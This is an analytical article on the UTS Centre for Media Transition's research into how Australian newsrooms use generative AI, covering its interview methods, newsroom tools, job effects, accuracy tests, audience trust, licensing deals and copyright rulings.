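# Research on generative AI in journalism by the UTS Centre for Media Transition

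## The Centre and how it studied newsrooms

The Centre for Media Transition is a research unit at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Since 2023 its researchers have studied how Australian newsrooms use generative AI, what editors fear from it and what rules they set for it. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned from training data. It reached the general public with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. The Centre's main works on the subject are two reports, *Gen AI and Journalism* (December 2023) and a successor subtitled *Towards common principles* (August 2025), and an academic article, Davis and Attard's *The morass is just getting ... deeper and deeper and deeper* (2025), which draws on the interviews behind both reports.

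A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next, after training on vast amounts of text. Because it works by prediction, it can produce hallucinations, which are false or invented output stated as fact. Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this problem by fetching documents for the model to answer from. Publishers have mixed feelings about this technique because the documents are often their own news stories.

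Newsrooms care most about a simpler distinction between back-end and audience-facing use. Back-end use, such as tagging, transcription and search headlines, stays inside the newsroom, and the audience does not read its output as journalism. Audience-facing use results in something the newsroom publishes or broadcasts.

### Who did the research

The Centre for Media Transition opened in 2017 as a joint venture between the university's law faculty and the faculty that teaches journalism. In the opening address, the American journalism professor Jeff Jarvis told media organisations to recognise why their audiences had gone elsewhere, according to the Centre for Media Transition (2017). The Centre's aims include recommending legal reform, helping news companies find sustainable business models and fostering quality journalism. It has consulted for Australia's competition and communications regulators.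 It is fair to say that the Centre supports the news industry but also takes a legal interest in its conduct.

Monica Attard and Michael Davis wrote or co-wrote all three publications. Attard is co-director of the Centre and head of journalism at UTS. She spent 28 years at the ABC, Australia's main public broadcaster. Davis, a research fellow with a doctorate in philosophy, used to work on disinformation at the communications regulator.

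Tamara Markus and Miguel D'Souza joined them in writing the second report, Attard, Davis and colleagues' *Gen AI and Journalism* (2025). Markus is a graduate lawyer who had worked in broadcast television. D'Souza is a journalist and trainer with more than 20 years in online news. He was Google's News Teaching Fellow from 2020 to 2022, and his biography in the report lists his current job as a trainer with the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for newsrooms. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, paid for the report, as Attard (2025) acknowledged on its release, and for the journal article. The Centre's advisory board includes a public-affairs manager at Microsoft, a Network Ten reporter and the corporate-affairs director of SBS, the multicultural public broadcaster, according to the Centre for Media Transition's *Who we are*.

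These ties are worth mentioning but are probably not a major concern. Google and Microsoft both sell the kind of product that the studies examine, but the findings don't favour either company. Many participants told Davis and Attard that the biggest threat came from technology platforms that keep readers by using information scraped from news sites. A bias towards the newsrooms is more plausible, because the lead author of the reports is a former ABC journalist, the ABC and SBS were among the subjects, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks.

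### Twelve interviews in 2023

Attard, Davis and their co-author Main first reviewed the literature in mid-2023 and based their questions on it. Between July and October they interviewed 11 editors and one product lead (the person in charge of a newsroom's digital tools) at eight organisations. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning everyone got the same core questions, some newsrooms got questions of their own, and the interviewer could follow up on answers. The questions covered the uses of AI, its practical limits, and its risks to ethics, trust, the law and the industry.

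The Centre for Media Transition (2023) lists the ABC, SBS, the *Sydney Morning Herald*, Guardian Australia, the *Daily Mail*, the radio company Southern Cross Austereo and the regional publisher Australian Community Media among the participants. News Corp Australia, the country's largest newspaper publisher, declined to take part, so a large part of the Australian press is missing from the research. The 2023 report names its twelve interviewees, which lets readers judge who is speaking but also means the interviewees were talking on the record about their employers.

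Readers sometimes confuse this report with *Generative AI & Journalism: A Rapid Risk-Based Review*, which came out six months earlier, in June 2023. B. Jones, E. Luger and R. Jones wrote that review at the University of Edinburgh.

### Fourteen organisations in 2024

For the second round, from August to November 2024, the researchers interviewed people at 14 organisations, including most of the eight from the year before. They added lifestyle publishing to see whether newsrooms that produce softer journalism would take more risks with AI. Where they could, they spoke to both an editor and a product lead in each newsroom, because the two jobs have competing priorities.

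Attard and colleagues count 13 news editors and six product leads, and the Centre for Media Transition (2025) gives the total as 19. Davis and Attard's participant list has only 18 entries for this round. One person on the list is both a news editor and a product manager, and counting that person in both groups gives exactly 13 and six. The study therefore probably had 18 participants, but the difference doesn't affect the findings.

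How those people divide up matters more. The same list gives each participant's role and kind of employer, and a count from it looks like this:

| Kind of organisation | 2023 interviews | 2024 interviews | 2024 workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public broadcasters | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Newspapers and their websites | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Commercial radio | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Online-only outlets | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Commercial television | 0 | 1 | 0 |
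| Total | 12 | 18 | 12 |

The whole project had one participant from commercial television. When Davis and Attard compare radio with print, or regional outlets with national ones, they have a handful of people on each side.

The one-day workshop took place at UTS in November 2024. The Centre ran it with RMIT University in Melbourne and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a national research centre. Twelve of the sixteen participants were editors and product managers from newsrooms. The other four, two from AI companies and two industry consultants, joined only for the last session. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it.

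In the morning's first discussion, colleagues who study audiences showed slides of possible uses of AI and audiences' views of them. They asked participants which uses they had tried or considered and where they saw risk. Davis and Attard then led a session on principles, for which they had given everyone a handout of example guidelines from Australia, Britain and Europe, sorted under headings such as transparency, human oversight and restrictions on use. The last session dealt with problems that no newsroom can solve alone, including how to work with AI companies. Davis and Attard left the four outsiders' comments out of the journal article.

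The workshop was useful for letting editors compare notes, but it provides only weak independent confirmation of the interview findings. Many participants had already given interviews, and the researchers described the general themes of those interviews before asking for views. Some workshop findings also went into a separate RMIT-led report released in February 2025, so any agreement between the two reports may partly come from the same discussion.

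As is common in qualitative research, the researchers recorded and transcribed everything, then used NVivo software to sort the transcripts by theme. They took the broad themes from their research questions and drew the finer ones from the transcripts. Then they compared the answers by market (national, metropolitan or regional), medium, business model and the speaker's job. They do not report how closely two people sorting the same transcript would have agreed. For the article, they removed the names of participants and organisations, edited some quotations for clarity and reported only the findings that suited the journal's special issue on synthetic media (media that software has generated or altered).

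### What managers can tell a researcher

The main advantage of this method is access to unpublished information. One commercial radio network described an internal tool that gathers stories, drafts short bulletins and reads them in a computer-generated voice cloned from its own journalists. The network had not used the tool on air for news, so a study of broadcasts or a survey of listeners would have missed it. In an interview, an editor can also explain that a tool saves no time once somebody has to check its output, which a count of tools in use would not show. Because the researchers went back a year later, they could also see plans put into practice. A radio network that was looking into automated weather reports in 2023 had them on air in 2024.

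The participants were all editors and product managers, who know their policies better than they know their reporters' habits. In 2023, a news editor at a public broadcaster told the researchers, "The general policy is we don't want journalists using ChatGPT for their journalism." This is good evidence of the policy, but not of whether reporters followed it. Attard and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Medianet, a media-services company, in which 37 per cent of Australian journalists said they had used generative AI, up from 25 per cent the year before. Interviews with managers cannot show how much of that use was within the rules. Junior journalists' fears about their jobs are also described only by senior people, most of whom thought those fears misplaced in the short term.

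The researchers also did not test any output for errors. One interviewee said that a broadcaster's own transcription model handled Australian place names better than an off-the-shelf product did. That may well be true, but it is a user's impression, unsupported by an error count. Editors also talked a great deal about audience trust, but they were giving their own beliefs about the audience. Audiences' own views are covered in other research, such as RMIT University's *AI-generated journalism falls short of audiences' expectations* (2025), which found that misleading or deceptive content was the top concern for both journalists and audiences.

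Davis and Attard found less alarm and more experimentation in 2024 than in 2023, but some of that change may reflect whom they spoke to. They spoke to one product lead in 2023 and six in 2024, and they note that product teams saw potential in more uses than editors did. I doubt this explains all of the change, since the weather reports did go to air.

Davis and Attard's boldest claim is that AI uptake in Australian newsrooms is low because of concern for news integrity, their term for the reliability of news together with its role in public life and its treatment after publication. Interviewees gave this reason, but the concern was just as strong at the organisations that had gone furthest with AI, so it cannot explain why some newsrooms adopted AI and others did not. Davis and Attard attribute those differences largely to resources, market and medium. Concern for integrity could still explain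 low uptake across the country, but to show that, the researchers would need to compare Australia with a place where journalists are less concerned, and all their interviewees worked in Australian newsrooms. Interviewees may also find it more flattering to tell a researcher about their principles than about a lack of money, though many mentioned money too.

The finding that Australian journalists have been slow to adopt AI comes from other people's surveys, and the comparison is rough. For one of their international figures, the researchers rely on a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of 221 respondents from the Global South and emerging economies, in which nearly half of the journalists used AI daily. That figure is for AI in general, while the Medianet figure is for generative AI. Australia may well lag behind similar countries, but these two figures do not establish it.

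Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) write in *AI Adoption by UK Journalists*, a report for the Reuters Institute, that interviews with small samples give valuable insights, but that generalising about journalists requires a larger and more representative sample. They surveyed such a sample in Britain. By that standard, twelve interviews are a small sample for the 2023 investigation that the Centre calls "widescale" in its summary of *Gen AI and Journalism*.

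The interviews are also getting old. The most recent was already 13 months old when the journal published *The morass is just getting ... deeper and deeper and deeper* on 31 December 2025, and it is more than two years old as of December 2026. A newsroom that ruled out a use of generative AI in 2024 may have adopted it since. Davis and Attard describe the article as part of an ongoing study, and the Centre's staff list includes a research assistant on the generative AI project.

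## What newsrooms use generative AI for, and what it means for jobs

In 2023 most editors in the Centre's first study were "testing and learning". Some encouraged their staff to experiment but banned them from publishing the results. Others limited the experiments to a small team. The editors hoped AI would take over tedious tasks such as tagging stories and writing headlines that help search engines find them.

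The two reports differ slightly on how far newsrooms had got by then. According to the Centre's summary of the first report, no newsroom officially used generative AI for research or for writing whole articles. In the 2025 report, however, Attard and colleagues recall that some newsrooms had officially adopted it for research in 2023, particularly to analyse and summarise large amounts of information. In their final chapter, they say no newsroom had got beyond testing and learning that year. Perhaps they counted an approved trial as adoption in one passage but not the other. The 2023 summary is probably more reliable, since the Centre wrote it soon after the interviews.

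The most publicised Australian case that year involved News Corp Australia, which was not part of the study. In August 2023 Guardian Australia reported that the company was using AI to produce 3,000 local stories a week. Its executive chairman, Michael Miller, had told a publishing conference that a team of four produced the stories, on subjects such as weather, fuel prices and traffic. News Corp replied that it had automated updates like these for years and that journalists oversaw them.

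The dispute was partly about terminology. A program that inserts today's petrol price into a fixed sentence is automation, not generative AI. Attard and colleagues found that many journalists in 2023 were unsure which of the two they had been using. The claim about oversight matters more. Four people producing 3,000 items in a five-day week would have about three minutes for each, so they could not have checked every item closely.

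### What had changed by late 2024

By the second round of interviews, radio networks were trying out synthetic voices and several newsrooms were generating images for internal use. Staff used AI to summarise the many press releases they received, and larger organisations were building their own tools. Very little of this reached the audience, apart from service information such as weather and fuel prices. No participating newsroom published AI summaries of its articles, although the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg already did.

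Back-end use varied a lot. SBS needed transcripts of its audio and video as a first step in much of its work. The *Newcastle Herald*, a regional daily, mainly used AI for search headlines, which it kept separate from the headlines its readers saw. AAP, the national newswire, was experimenting with programs that search social media for false claims. The men's lifestyle magazine *Man of Many* used AI to help write social media posts and ran freelancers' work through a detector to check whether AI had written it.

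The ABC experimented widely but published little of the output. As an internal test, it made a Chinese-language audio bulletin, for which AI wrote the first draft and a synthetic voice read it. It also used an image tool to extend the edges of a photograph of a racing car. The tool filled the space with distorted graphics instead of the brand names on the trackside advertising. Matt Brown, the ABC's news standards editor, thought this was not a terrible distortion of the truth but still made the photograph untrustworthy.

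Three projects show why some uses got further than others.

Southern Cross Austereo had 99 radio stations and was legally required to broadcast local content. Its then head of news, Melanie Withnall, said in 2023 that a weather report lasted less than ten seconds and might be identical all week, but somebody still had to record it. She thought automation could save "a good couple of hours" of someone's time. One report for each station would add up to less than 16.5 minutes of audio, so most of that saving would have to come from the work around the recording or from repeating the report during the day.

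The ABC described a similar service it had piloted, in which a data feed supplies the local forecast, AI turns it into a script, and a synthetic voice reads it. The ABC can then put the audio in a particular player or target listeners by internet address, which gives a rough location. Weather suits this because the facts come from a reliable feed and an editor can check the script before the voice reads it. By 2025, Southern Cross Austereo's chief executive was describing fuel and weather reports as the company's main on-air use of AI.

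ABC journalists wondered whether AI could turn the broadcaster's online articles into short radio scripts. Craig McCosker, a product strategy manager, wrote the prompts, and journalists tested the output during their normal work by comparing it with what they would have written themselves. They found it too unreliable, and the ABC shelved the idea. McCosker said of a related trial that the results looked like news headlines but missed things in the detail. The ABC has not published an error rate, so it is hard to say how unreliable the scripts were. The task is harder than reading out a forecast because it involves deciding what to leave out.

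**The archive assistant** began as a tool for ABC strategy staff, who used to carry a briefcase full of papers to Senate hearings. Arul Baskaran, who leads the ABC's Innovation Lab, called the papers "training data", but the ABC's technical description is of retrieval-augmented generation, which doesn't require retraining the model. The system stores the documents in a vector database, which represents passages as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The user can see the underlying queries and references.

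The ABC later connected the assistant to its publishing system and added five years of published stories and podcast transcripts, so that programme makers could look up what the broadcaster had already reported. The system was still in development when Attard and colleagues wrote. The references are probably its best feature, because a journalist can open the original story instead of trusting the answer. They do not help with gaps in the archive, and Attard and colleagues note a worry that tools limited to a newsroom's own archive will repeat the biases of its past coverage.

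News Corp launched its own archive tool, NewsGPT, in March 2025. It draws on the models behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Julian Delany, the company's chief technology officer, said it would "support the creative process" and streamline daily tasks. Journalists at *The Australian*, the *Courier Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* objected that it could also adopt a particular style and generate a custom article. Their objection was reasonable, because a tool with those abilities can do more than search an archive. Attard and colleagues relied on press reports for this dispute, so they had less evidence than they did for the ABC.

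### When is a tool worth having?

Editors in the second study thought a tool wasn't worth having if checking its output took more time than the tool saved. They also saw less point in using AI for research that a person could easily do without it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a journalist needs 20 minutes to turn an article into a radio script. An AI tool drafts one in a minute, and the journalist spends 8 minutes checking it. One draft in four needs another 12 minutes of repairs, an average of 3 minutes per script. The total is 12 minutes, so the tool saves 8. If checking takes 15 minutes and half the drafts need repairs, the total is 1 + 15 + 6 = 22 minutes, which is 2 minutes longer than working without the tool.

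The time spent setting up the tool also matters. If building and testing the better version took 500 hours, the newsroom would need to produce 3,750 scripts to save that much time. That would take 38 days at 100 scripts a day, or more than a year at ten a day.

Limited resources restrict what small newsrooms can do with AI. A journalist at the *Newcastle Herald* wanted to use it more for administrative work but said the paper probably lacked the resources to experiment as much as it would like. Another masthead complained that off-the-shelf tools wrote headlines in American style, and it couldn't afford a custom model to fix this. Money was a constraint at bigger companies too. Network Ten's head of digital news said it did not train its own models because of the cost, and Brown said the ABC didn't have "$100 million spare" to experiment with. Brown suggested that newsrooms could share what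 they learn about off-the-shelf tools, so smaller ones would have less testing to do.

The test is sensible, but it counts only time, and some tools find things that people miss. One news manager at a commercial company pasted a press release into Microsoft's Copilot and got back a detail that the manager had skimmed past. At the Norwegian newspaper *VG*, a reporter wanted to search 6,000 pages of adoption records for signs of illegality. ChatGPT was no good at judging whether an adoption was illegal, so the reporter had a custom version look for seven specific warning signs. It ran overnight and produced 900 relevant findings. The reporter still had to assess them, but reading all the pages might have taken weeks.

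The other weakness is that the answer depends on how much checking people think they need. The manager who used Copilot said 18 months of using such tools had built trust in them. If that trust leads people to check less, a tool will pass the test more easily even if it makes just as many mistakes. The newsrooms also did not supply timings, so the finding that AI often saves no time rests mostly on editors' impressions. Medianet's 2025 survey provides some support for the finding. Half of its respondents said generative AI had not affected the speed and efficiency of their news gathering, 17 per cent reported a slight improvement and only 5 per cent a significant one. Those answers describe the tools of 2024 and could change if the tools improve.

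### How many journalists use it

Medianet's annual surveys are the best available record of adoption in Australia, though not a very precise one. In its *AI sparks concerns among journalists despite low usage, survey finds* (2024), 74 per cent of more than 800 journalists said they had not used generative AI in their work in 2023. The 37 per cent figure for 2024 comes from its *2025 Australian Media Landscape Report* (2025), which had a smaller sample of 521.

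In Medianet's *Australian Media Landscape Report* (2026), 54 per cent of 803 journalists said they had used generative AI in 2025, up 17 percentage points in a year. Medianet recruits respondents from its own contacts database and warns that they may not represent the whole profession. But a rise that large makes the Centre's account of low uptake look dated.

Journalists mostly used AI for the same kinds of work that editors had described. Half of Medianet's respondents used it to summarise documents, 46 per cent to transcribe audio or video, and 45 per cent to do background research. A quarter used it to draft copy. This is surprising because the editors had said they didn't want AI writing stories, although Medianet also surveyed freelancers and people at many other organisations. Only 14 per cent said AI was integrated into their newsroom, so much of the use may come from journalists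 choosing their own tools.

Attard and colleagues' evidence that Australia lags behind other countries is weak, because the Thomson Reuters Foundation survey they cite covered AI of all kinds. An Australian journalist who used ordinary transcription software every day could count as an AI user in that survey and a non-user in Medianet's. The foundation's figure is also for daily use, while Medianet's is for any use in the past year. Using the foundation's figure for any use, 81.7 per cent, would make the gap look much larger but would not make the comparison fairer.

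More recent international figures also suggest that Australian journalists lag in using AI. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) discusses a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, a public-relations company. About a fifth did not use AI, down from a third the year before. The Australian share who had not used generative AI fell from 63 per cent to 46 per cent. If the two surveys are at all comparable, Australians started later and are catching up.

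Davis (2025) thought there was "good reason to proceed cautiously" with generative AI, given the risks to news integrity. Attard and colleagues thought caution might also have drawbacks. They noted that many overseas publishers use synthetic voices to read articles aloud, which helps people with poor eyesight and readers on the move. At Norway's *Aftenposten*, as many readers use this feature as listen to the paper's podcasts. *The Australian* had started doing something similar, but other Australian papers had not yet done so. Using AI to read out articles that an editor has already checked seems like a fairly safe way to start.

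### Tasks and jobs

Most editors in both studies thought AI would change journalists' tasks without eliminating their jobs. They wanted it to do the "grunt work" so that reporters could spend more time on original stories. Fayad Tohme, then chief digital officer of the Australian Radio Network, said journalists could do interviews and local investigations instead of scanning websites, summarising them and recording the results. Attard and colleagues largely accept this view of reporting, but they expect some tasks that now need dedicated staff to be automated.

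A company can cut jobs without fully automating any of them. If AI takes over a quarter of the work of four subeditors, who edit and check reporters' copy, the company can manage with three. Management could instead keep all four and give them more time for difficult stories, but the technology doesn't guarantee that.

News Corp journalists were worried about Story Cutter, a tool the company was developing to edit and produce copy, which could reduce or remove the need for subeditors. In 2024 the science magazine *Cosmos* used AI to generate short explainers from articles in its own archive. Its freelancers protested, and the magazine paused the project after a public backlash. The journalists' union, the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, issued a draft position statement in 2023 that stressed the importance of journalists' work and called for attention to consultation and moral rights,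 which include an author's right to be credited. The union has also asked the government for a comprehensive AI Act.

Davis told a community broadcasting conference that early fears about AI, including fears of job losses, had "calmed down", according to radioinfo's *AI and Media*. That fits the interviews with editors but not Medianet's surveys, in which the share of journalists who had lost work to generative AI, or knew someone who had, rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 16 per cent in 2024 and 22 per cent in 2025. Freelancers, casual workers and people in radio and podcasting were among the worst affected.

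The 22 per cent figure combines the 9 per cent who had lost work themselves, about 70 people in the sample, with the 13 per cent who only knew someone who had, and several of those 13 per cent could have been thinking of the same colleague. Respondents judged for themselves whether AI was the cause, at a time when newsrooms were cutting costs for many other reasons. Medianet's *Top 4 Findings of the 2026 Australian Media Landscape Report* (2026) puts the finding under the heading "Journalists are losing jobs to AI", but the question was about lost work, which for a freelancer might mean a few commissions.

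One respondent said their employer had made them redundant in 2025 after introducing AI for newsgathering and drafting copy. Another said a former employer had decided not to replace subeditors who left, because AI would do the first edit and people would do the final check. Anonymous comments can't establish how common this is, but an editor who doesn't replace departing staff could truthfully say that AI had replaced nobody, even as the number of jobs fell.

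Young journalists have the most reason to worry. Editors in the Centre's studies mostly thought their fears were exaggerated, but one of Medianet's respondents said their team was already giving AI the low-level work that beginners used to do, and that the results were often as good as an entry-level writer's. If that becomes common, newsrooms will have to find another way to train the people who are supposed to check the AI.

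## Risks to accuracy, trust and copyright

In 2023 the editors' most immediate worry was verification, or establishing that a picture, recording or document from outside the newsroom is genuine. Deepfakes, fabricated or altered images, videos or recordings that pass for real, had made this harder, and one editor told Davis and Attard that "the fakes are coming at us all the time."

Reverse image search, a standard check, looks for earlier copies of a picture on the web. It is good at catching an old photograph with a new caption, because it finds the original with its real date and place. But it finds no earlier copy of either a newly generated image or a genuine photograph that a witness has just taken, so it can't distinguish between them. In the first study, one newsroom's checks led it to pull stories minutes before publication.

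By late 2024 editors had become less worried about many of the risks of AI, but not about being deceived by AI-generated material. At the *Newcastle Herald* one concern was "us being had by AI" because staff were so busy. The paper's response was the traditional one of finding several reliable sources. Regional newsrooms have an advantage because their original stories mostly involve people whom the journalists know or who already appear in the archive, whereas national newsrooms often have to judge video from places where they have no staff.

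Detection software is useful but limited. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told Attard and colleagues that its staff compare the results of several detectors and usually consult a digital forensics expert if a deepfake is very convincing. Detectors trained on similar fakes will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

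The BBC's verification unit has a detector that identifies fake photographs with 90 per cent accuracy. If a newsroom received 1,000 pictures, 20 of them fake, and the detector was right 90 per cent of the time on both fake and genuine pictures, it would catch 18 fakes and miss two. It would also flag 98 of the 980 genuine pictures. Only 18 of the 116 flagged pictures, or about 16 per cent, would be fake, so somebody would still have to check all 116.

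False alarms matter because of what researchers call the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated, and a detector that wrongly flags the recording makes the lie more believable.

### Errors in what AI produces

Newsrooms can also create errors themselves. In January 2024, a Nine News bulletin in Melbourne showed a photograph of Georgie Purcell, a Victorian MP, that someone had extended with an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop. The tool filled in the area below the original frame and gave Purcell a bare midriff, although she had been wearing a dress. The case started a debate about bias as well as accuracy, because the software had made a female politician's clothes more revealing.

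The *Los Angeles Times* took a bigger risk with Insights, a tool that adds opposing views to opinion columns without an editor checking them first. Many readers thought the text it added to one column promoted the Ku Klux Klan, though the columnist thought they had misread it. The paper removed the tool from that column, kept it on others and reportedly lost subscribers.

A less dramatic risk is bland writing, which the Centre's researchers called the "beigification of news" in 2023. Language models tend towards the most typical way of writing something, so their output can lose an outlet's voice or miss the nuances of Australian English. Blandness is harder to catch than a wrong date because a bland article may contain no factual errors.

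Attard and colleagues rely heavily on a BBC test, published in February 2025, for evidence on accuracy. The BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and collected 100 answers from each. Its journalists found major problems in 51 per cent of the 400 answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19 per cent had incorrect statements, numbers or dates, and 13 per cent had altered or invented quotations. The errors included answers from ChatGPT and Copilot in which Rishi Sunak was still prime minister.

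The 51 per cent figure includes answers that lacked context or confused opinion with fact, so it doesn't mean that half the answers were false. Attard and colleagues blur this distinction when they later describe the same 51 per cent as "significant inaccuracies and distorted content".

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. The later test used more languages and different assessors, so the drop from 51 to 45 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress. The companies behind the assistants have since replaced the models used in both tests several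 times, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often an assistant gets the news wrong in late 2026.

The 2025 report by Attard and colleagues also mentions a hallucination rate of 79 per cent for one newer system. This figure needs even more caution because it came from a test of deliberately difficult factual questions. Journalists can expect far fewer errors when they ask a model to summarise a press release.

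### Integrity or cost?

These worries all concern news integrity, which Davis and Attard use to explain the low uptake of AI in Australia. In their account, news serves democracy by informing the public, holding powerful people to account and providing a forum for debate. People will trust it only if they believe that poor practice and commercial pressure haven't undermined that role. AI can threaten news integrity by weakening reporting and checking in the newsroom. It can also do so after publication, when a chatbot distorts an accurate story and the newsroom has no way to correct the chatbot's version.

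This idea is broader than editorial standards, and it reflects the interviews. Many participants thought they could manage hallucinations and bias with ordinary editing, but they had no such control over technology platforms.

In the 2025 report, Attard and colleagues give more weight to a simpler explanation. They say low usage seems to come partly from concern for integrity and partly from a feeling that the tools offer too little for the time and other resources they require. These reasons overlap because much of that time goes to checking the output against the newsroom's standards. A website that didn't care about accuracy could skip that work. As one product lead told the researchers, "If you don't have those standards, you can get away with stuff."

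Some of the interviews support the integrity explanation. One participant described a very strict approach to AI in news and a looser one in other content, where audiences had different expectations. Both kinds of content drew on the same organisation's tools and budget, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The lifestyle publisher in the study experimented heavily with AI internally but was as reluctant as the news outlets to publish AI content, citing its membership of the Australian Press Council, which handles complaints about the press.

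In the Medianet surveys that Attard and colleagues cite, the share of journalists worried about generative AI's effect on journalism rose from 79 to 88 per cent in a year, while the share using it also rose. This suggests that concern isn't the main thing holding journalists back from using it. Adoption might have risen faster if journalists had been less worried, but the surveys can't show that.

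Concern about what happens to a story after publication is also a weak reason to avoid AI inside the newsroom, because banning staff from transcribing interviews with AI doesn't stop a chatbot from misquoting the finished article. The evidence best fits the view that concern for integrity mostly determines what newsrooms will let AI publish, while cost and usefulness determine how much they use it for everything else.

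### Will audiences return to familiar mastheads?

Some editors thought that if the internet filled up with fakes, people might go back to news organisations they knew. One said outlets like theirs could stand out because they had confirmed what happened. But another thought people would have to wade through an ever deeper "morass" to find reliable information, a remark that gave Davis and Attard's article its title.

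The evidence that audiences are returning to familiar outlets is weak. In July 2025, figures from OzTAM, which measures Australian television audiences, showed strong growth for the commercial networks' evening bulletins. News directors at the networks attributed the growth to fake video on social media, and Attard and colleagues suggest that the industry's caution "may be paying off". But ratings don't show why people watched. A busy period for news or a change in the programmes around a bulletin could also raise its audience, and news directors have an interest in saying that viewers trust them. Even if they were right, growth in television audiences wouldn't show that newspapers had benefited.

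Audiences are also more open to AI news than the editors might hope. In the 2025 Digital News Report, 21 per cent of Australians were comfortable with news produced mainly by AI, up four percentage points in a year. A third thought it would be more up to date. Australians overall still expected it to be less accurate and trustworthy than journalists' work, and were more comfortable with AI when it only assisted a journalist.

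The hope that people will return to trusted outlets also assumes that AI will flood the public with convincing falsehoods. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier disputed this in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They considered fears that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to individuals.

On the first fear, they argue that supply was never the main limit. False stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them. A small minority who wanted them did most of the reading, and more supply doesn't increase that demand. On quality, they argue that people could already make convincing fakes with ordinary editing software, and that something crude, such as an old photograph with a false caption, often deceives well enough. They also doubt that personalisation will make much difference, because political persuasion is difficult and a tailored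 message still has to reach its target.

The argument is persuasive about the public as a whole, though it predates cheap, common and realistic AI video. Attard and colleagues also acknowledge that the expected wave of deepfakes had less effect than newsrooms had feared. This is good for democracy, but it weakens the editors' hope, because people who rarely encounter fakes have little reason to get away from them.

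It is less reassuring for the people who verify content. Readers who follow a few established outlets may rarely see a deepfake, but journalists covering a breaking story must look for new footage from strangers, where fakes are most likely to be. Publishing a single fake can damage an outlet's reputation.

RMIT University found that journalists were poorly equipped to recognise AI-generated or edited material and could pass it on without realising. Only a quarter of the audience members it studied thought they had encountered generative AI in journalism, while about half weren't sure or suspected they had. Participants were more comfortable with journalists using AI for things the participants had done themselves, such as blurring part of an image. This suggests that audiences judge particular uses of AI rather than AI as a whole. Few of the newsrooms in the Centre's study had tested their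 own audiences' reactions, which is surprising given how often their editors mentioned trust.

### Blocking, licensing and lost readers

Attard and colleagues reported that newsrooms were already concerned in 2023 about AI companies using their archives. Many have since tried to block crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should avoid, but crawlers can ignore it. In June 2025 the BBC accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing so and reproducing BBC articles word for word. Blocking also doesn't affect copies that companies have already made, and several Australian participants felt that "the horse has bolted".

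Blocking also has a downside for the public. If only careless publishers let AI systems use their work, the systems will have worse material to draw on.

Publishers can instead sell AI companies access to their work. Columbia University's Tow Center counted nearly 70 such licensing deals in 2024. News Corp signed one with OpenAI that covers *The Australian* and several of its other Australian titles, and *Man of Many* made a deal with the smaller company ProRata in June 2025. Seven, the ABC, SBS and Australian Community Media formed an alliance in 2024 to negotiate together.

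A licensing deal brings in money and may give a newsroom access to better tools. The American outlet Axios said its agreement with OpenAI would pay for reporting in four more cities. But the terms are usually secret, so small publishers can't easily tell what their work is worth, and many never get an offer. "You just don't get in the door," one participant told Davis and Attard. Their interviewees commonly thought licensing would weaken the news business in the long run because it helps build the product that replaces visits to publishers' sites.

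Publishers have some evidence that this replacement is happening. Since May 2024 Google has placed AI Overviews, short generated summaries, above many of its search results. *Mail Online* reported that when a summary appeared, the share of people who clicked through to its site fell by 48.2 per cent on phones and by 56.1 per cent on desktop computers. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on links about half as often after seeing an AI summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of searches with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of searches without one.

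Attard and colleagues also cite less direct evidence from the *New York Times*, where search fell from 44 to 36.5 per cent of web traffic over the three years to April 2025. AI Overviews existed for only the last of those years, and search's share would also fall if more readers went straight to the site. Pew's comparison has a weakness too, because Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that need no further reading.

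Google replies that links inside AI Overviews attract more clicks than links outside them. That could be true even if total clicks are falling, because many people may read the summary and click on nothing. A publisher in mid-2025 couldn't keep its stories out of the summaries without leaving Google search altogether, according to Attard and colleagues, and few newsrooms could realistically do that.

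### What the courts and the government have decided

American courts matter to Australian publishers because the largest AI companies are American. Under US law, someone can copy a work without permission if the copying counts as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying (including whether it transforms the work into something new), the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the work's market.

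The first major AI ruling favoured the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool. A Delaware court decided in February 2025 that this wasn't fair use. In June, two California judges ruled for AI companies in cases brought by book authors. One found that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but did not extend this to pirated copies. The other ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market, but left open the possibility of better-prepared claims.

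Two of these cases have progressed since the Centre's report. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026, but it distinguished the company's search tool from generative AI. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which is much more relevant to newsrooms, was still pending in November, as *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026) noted.

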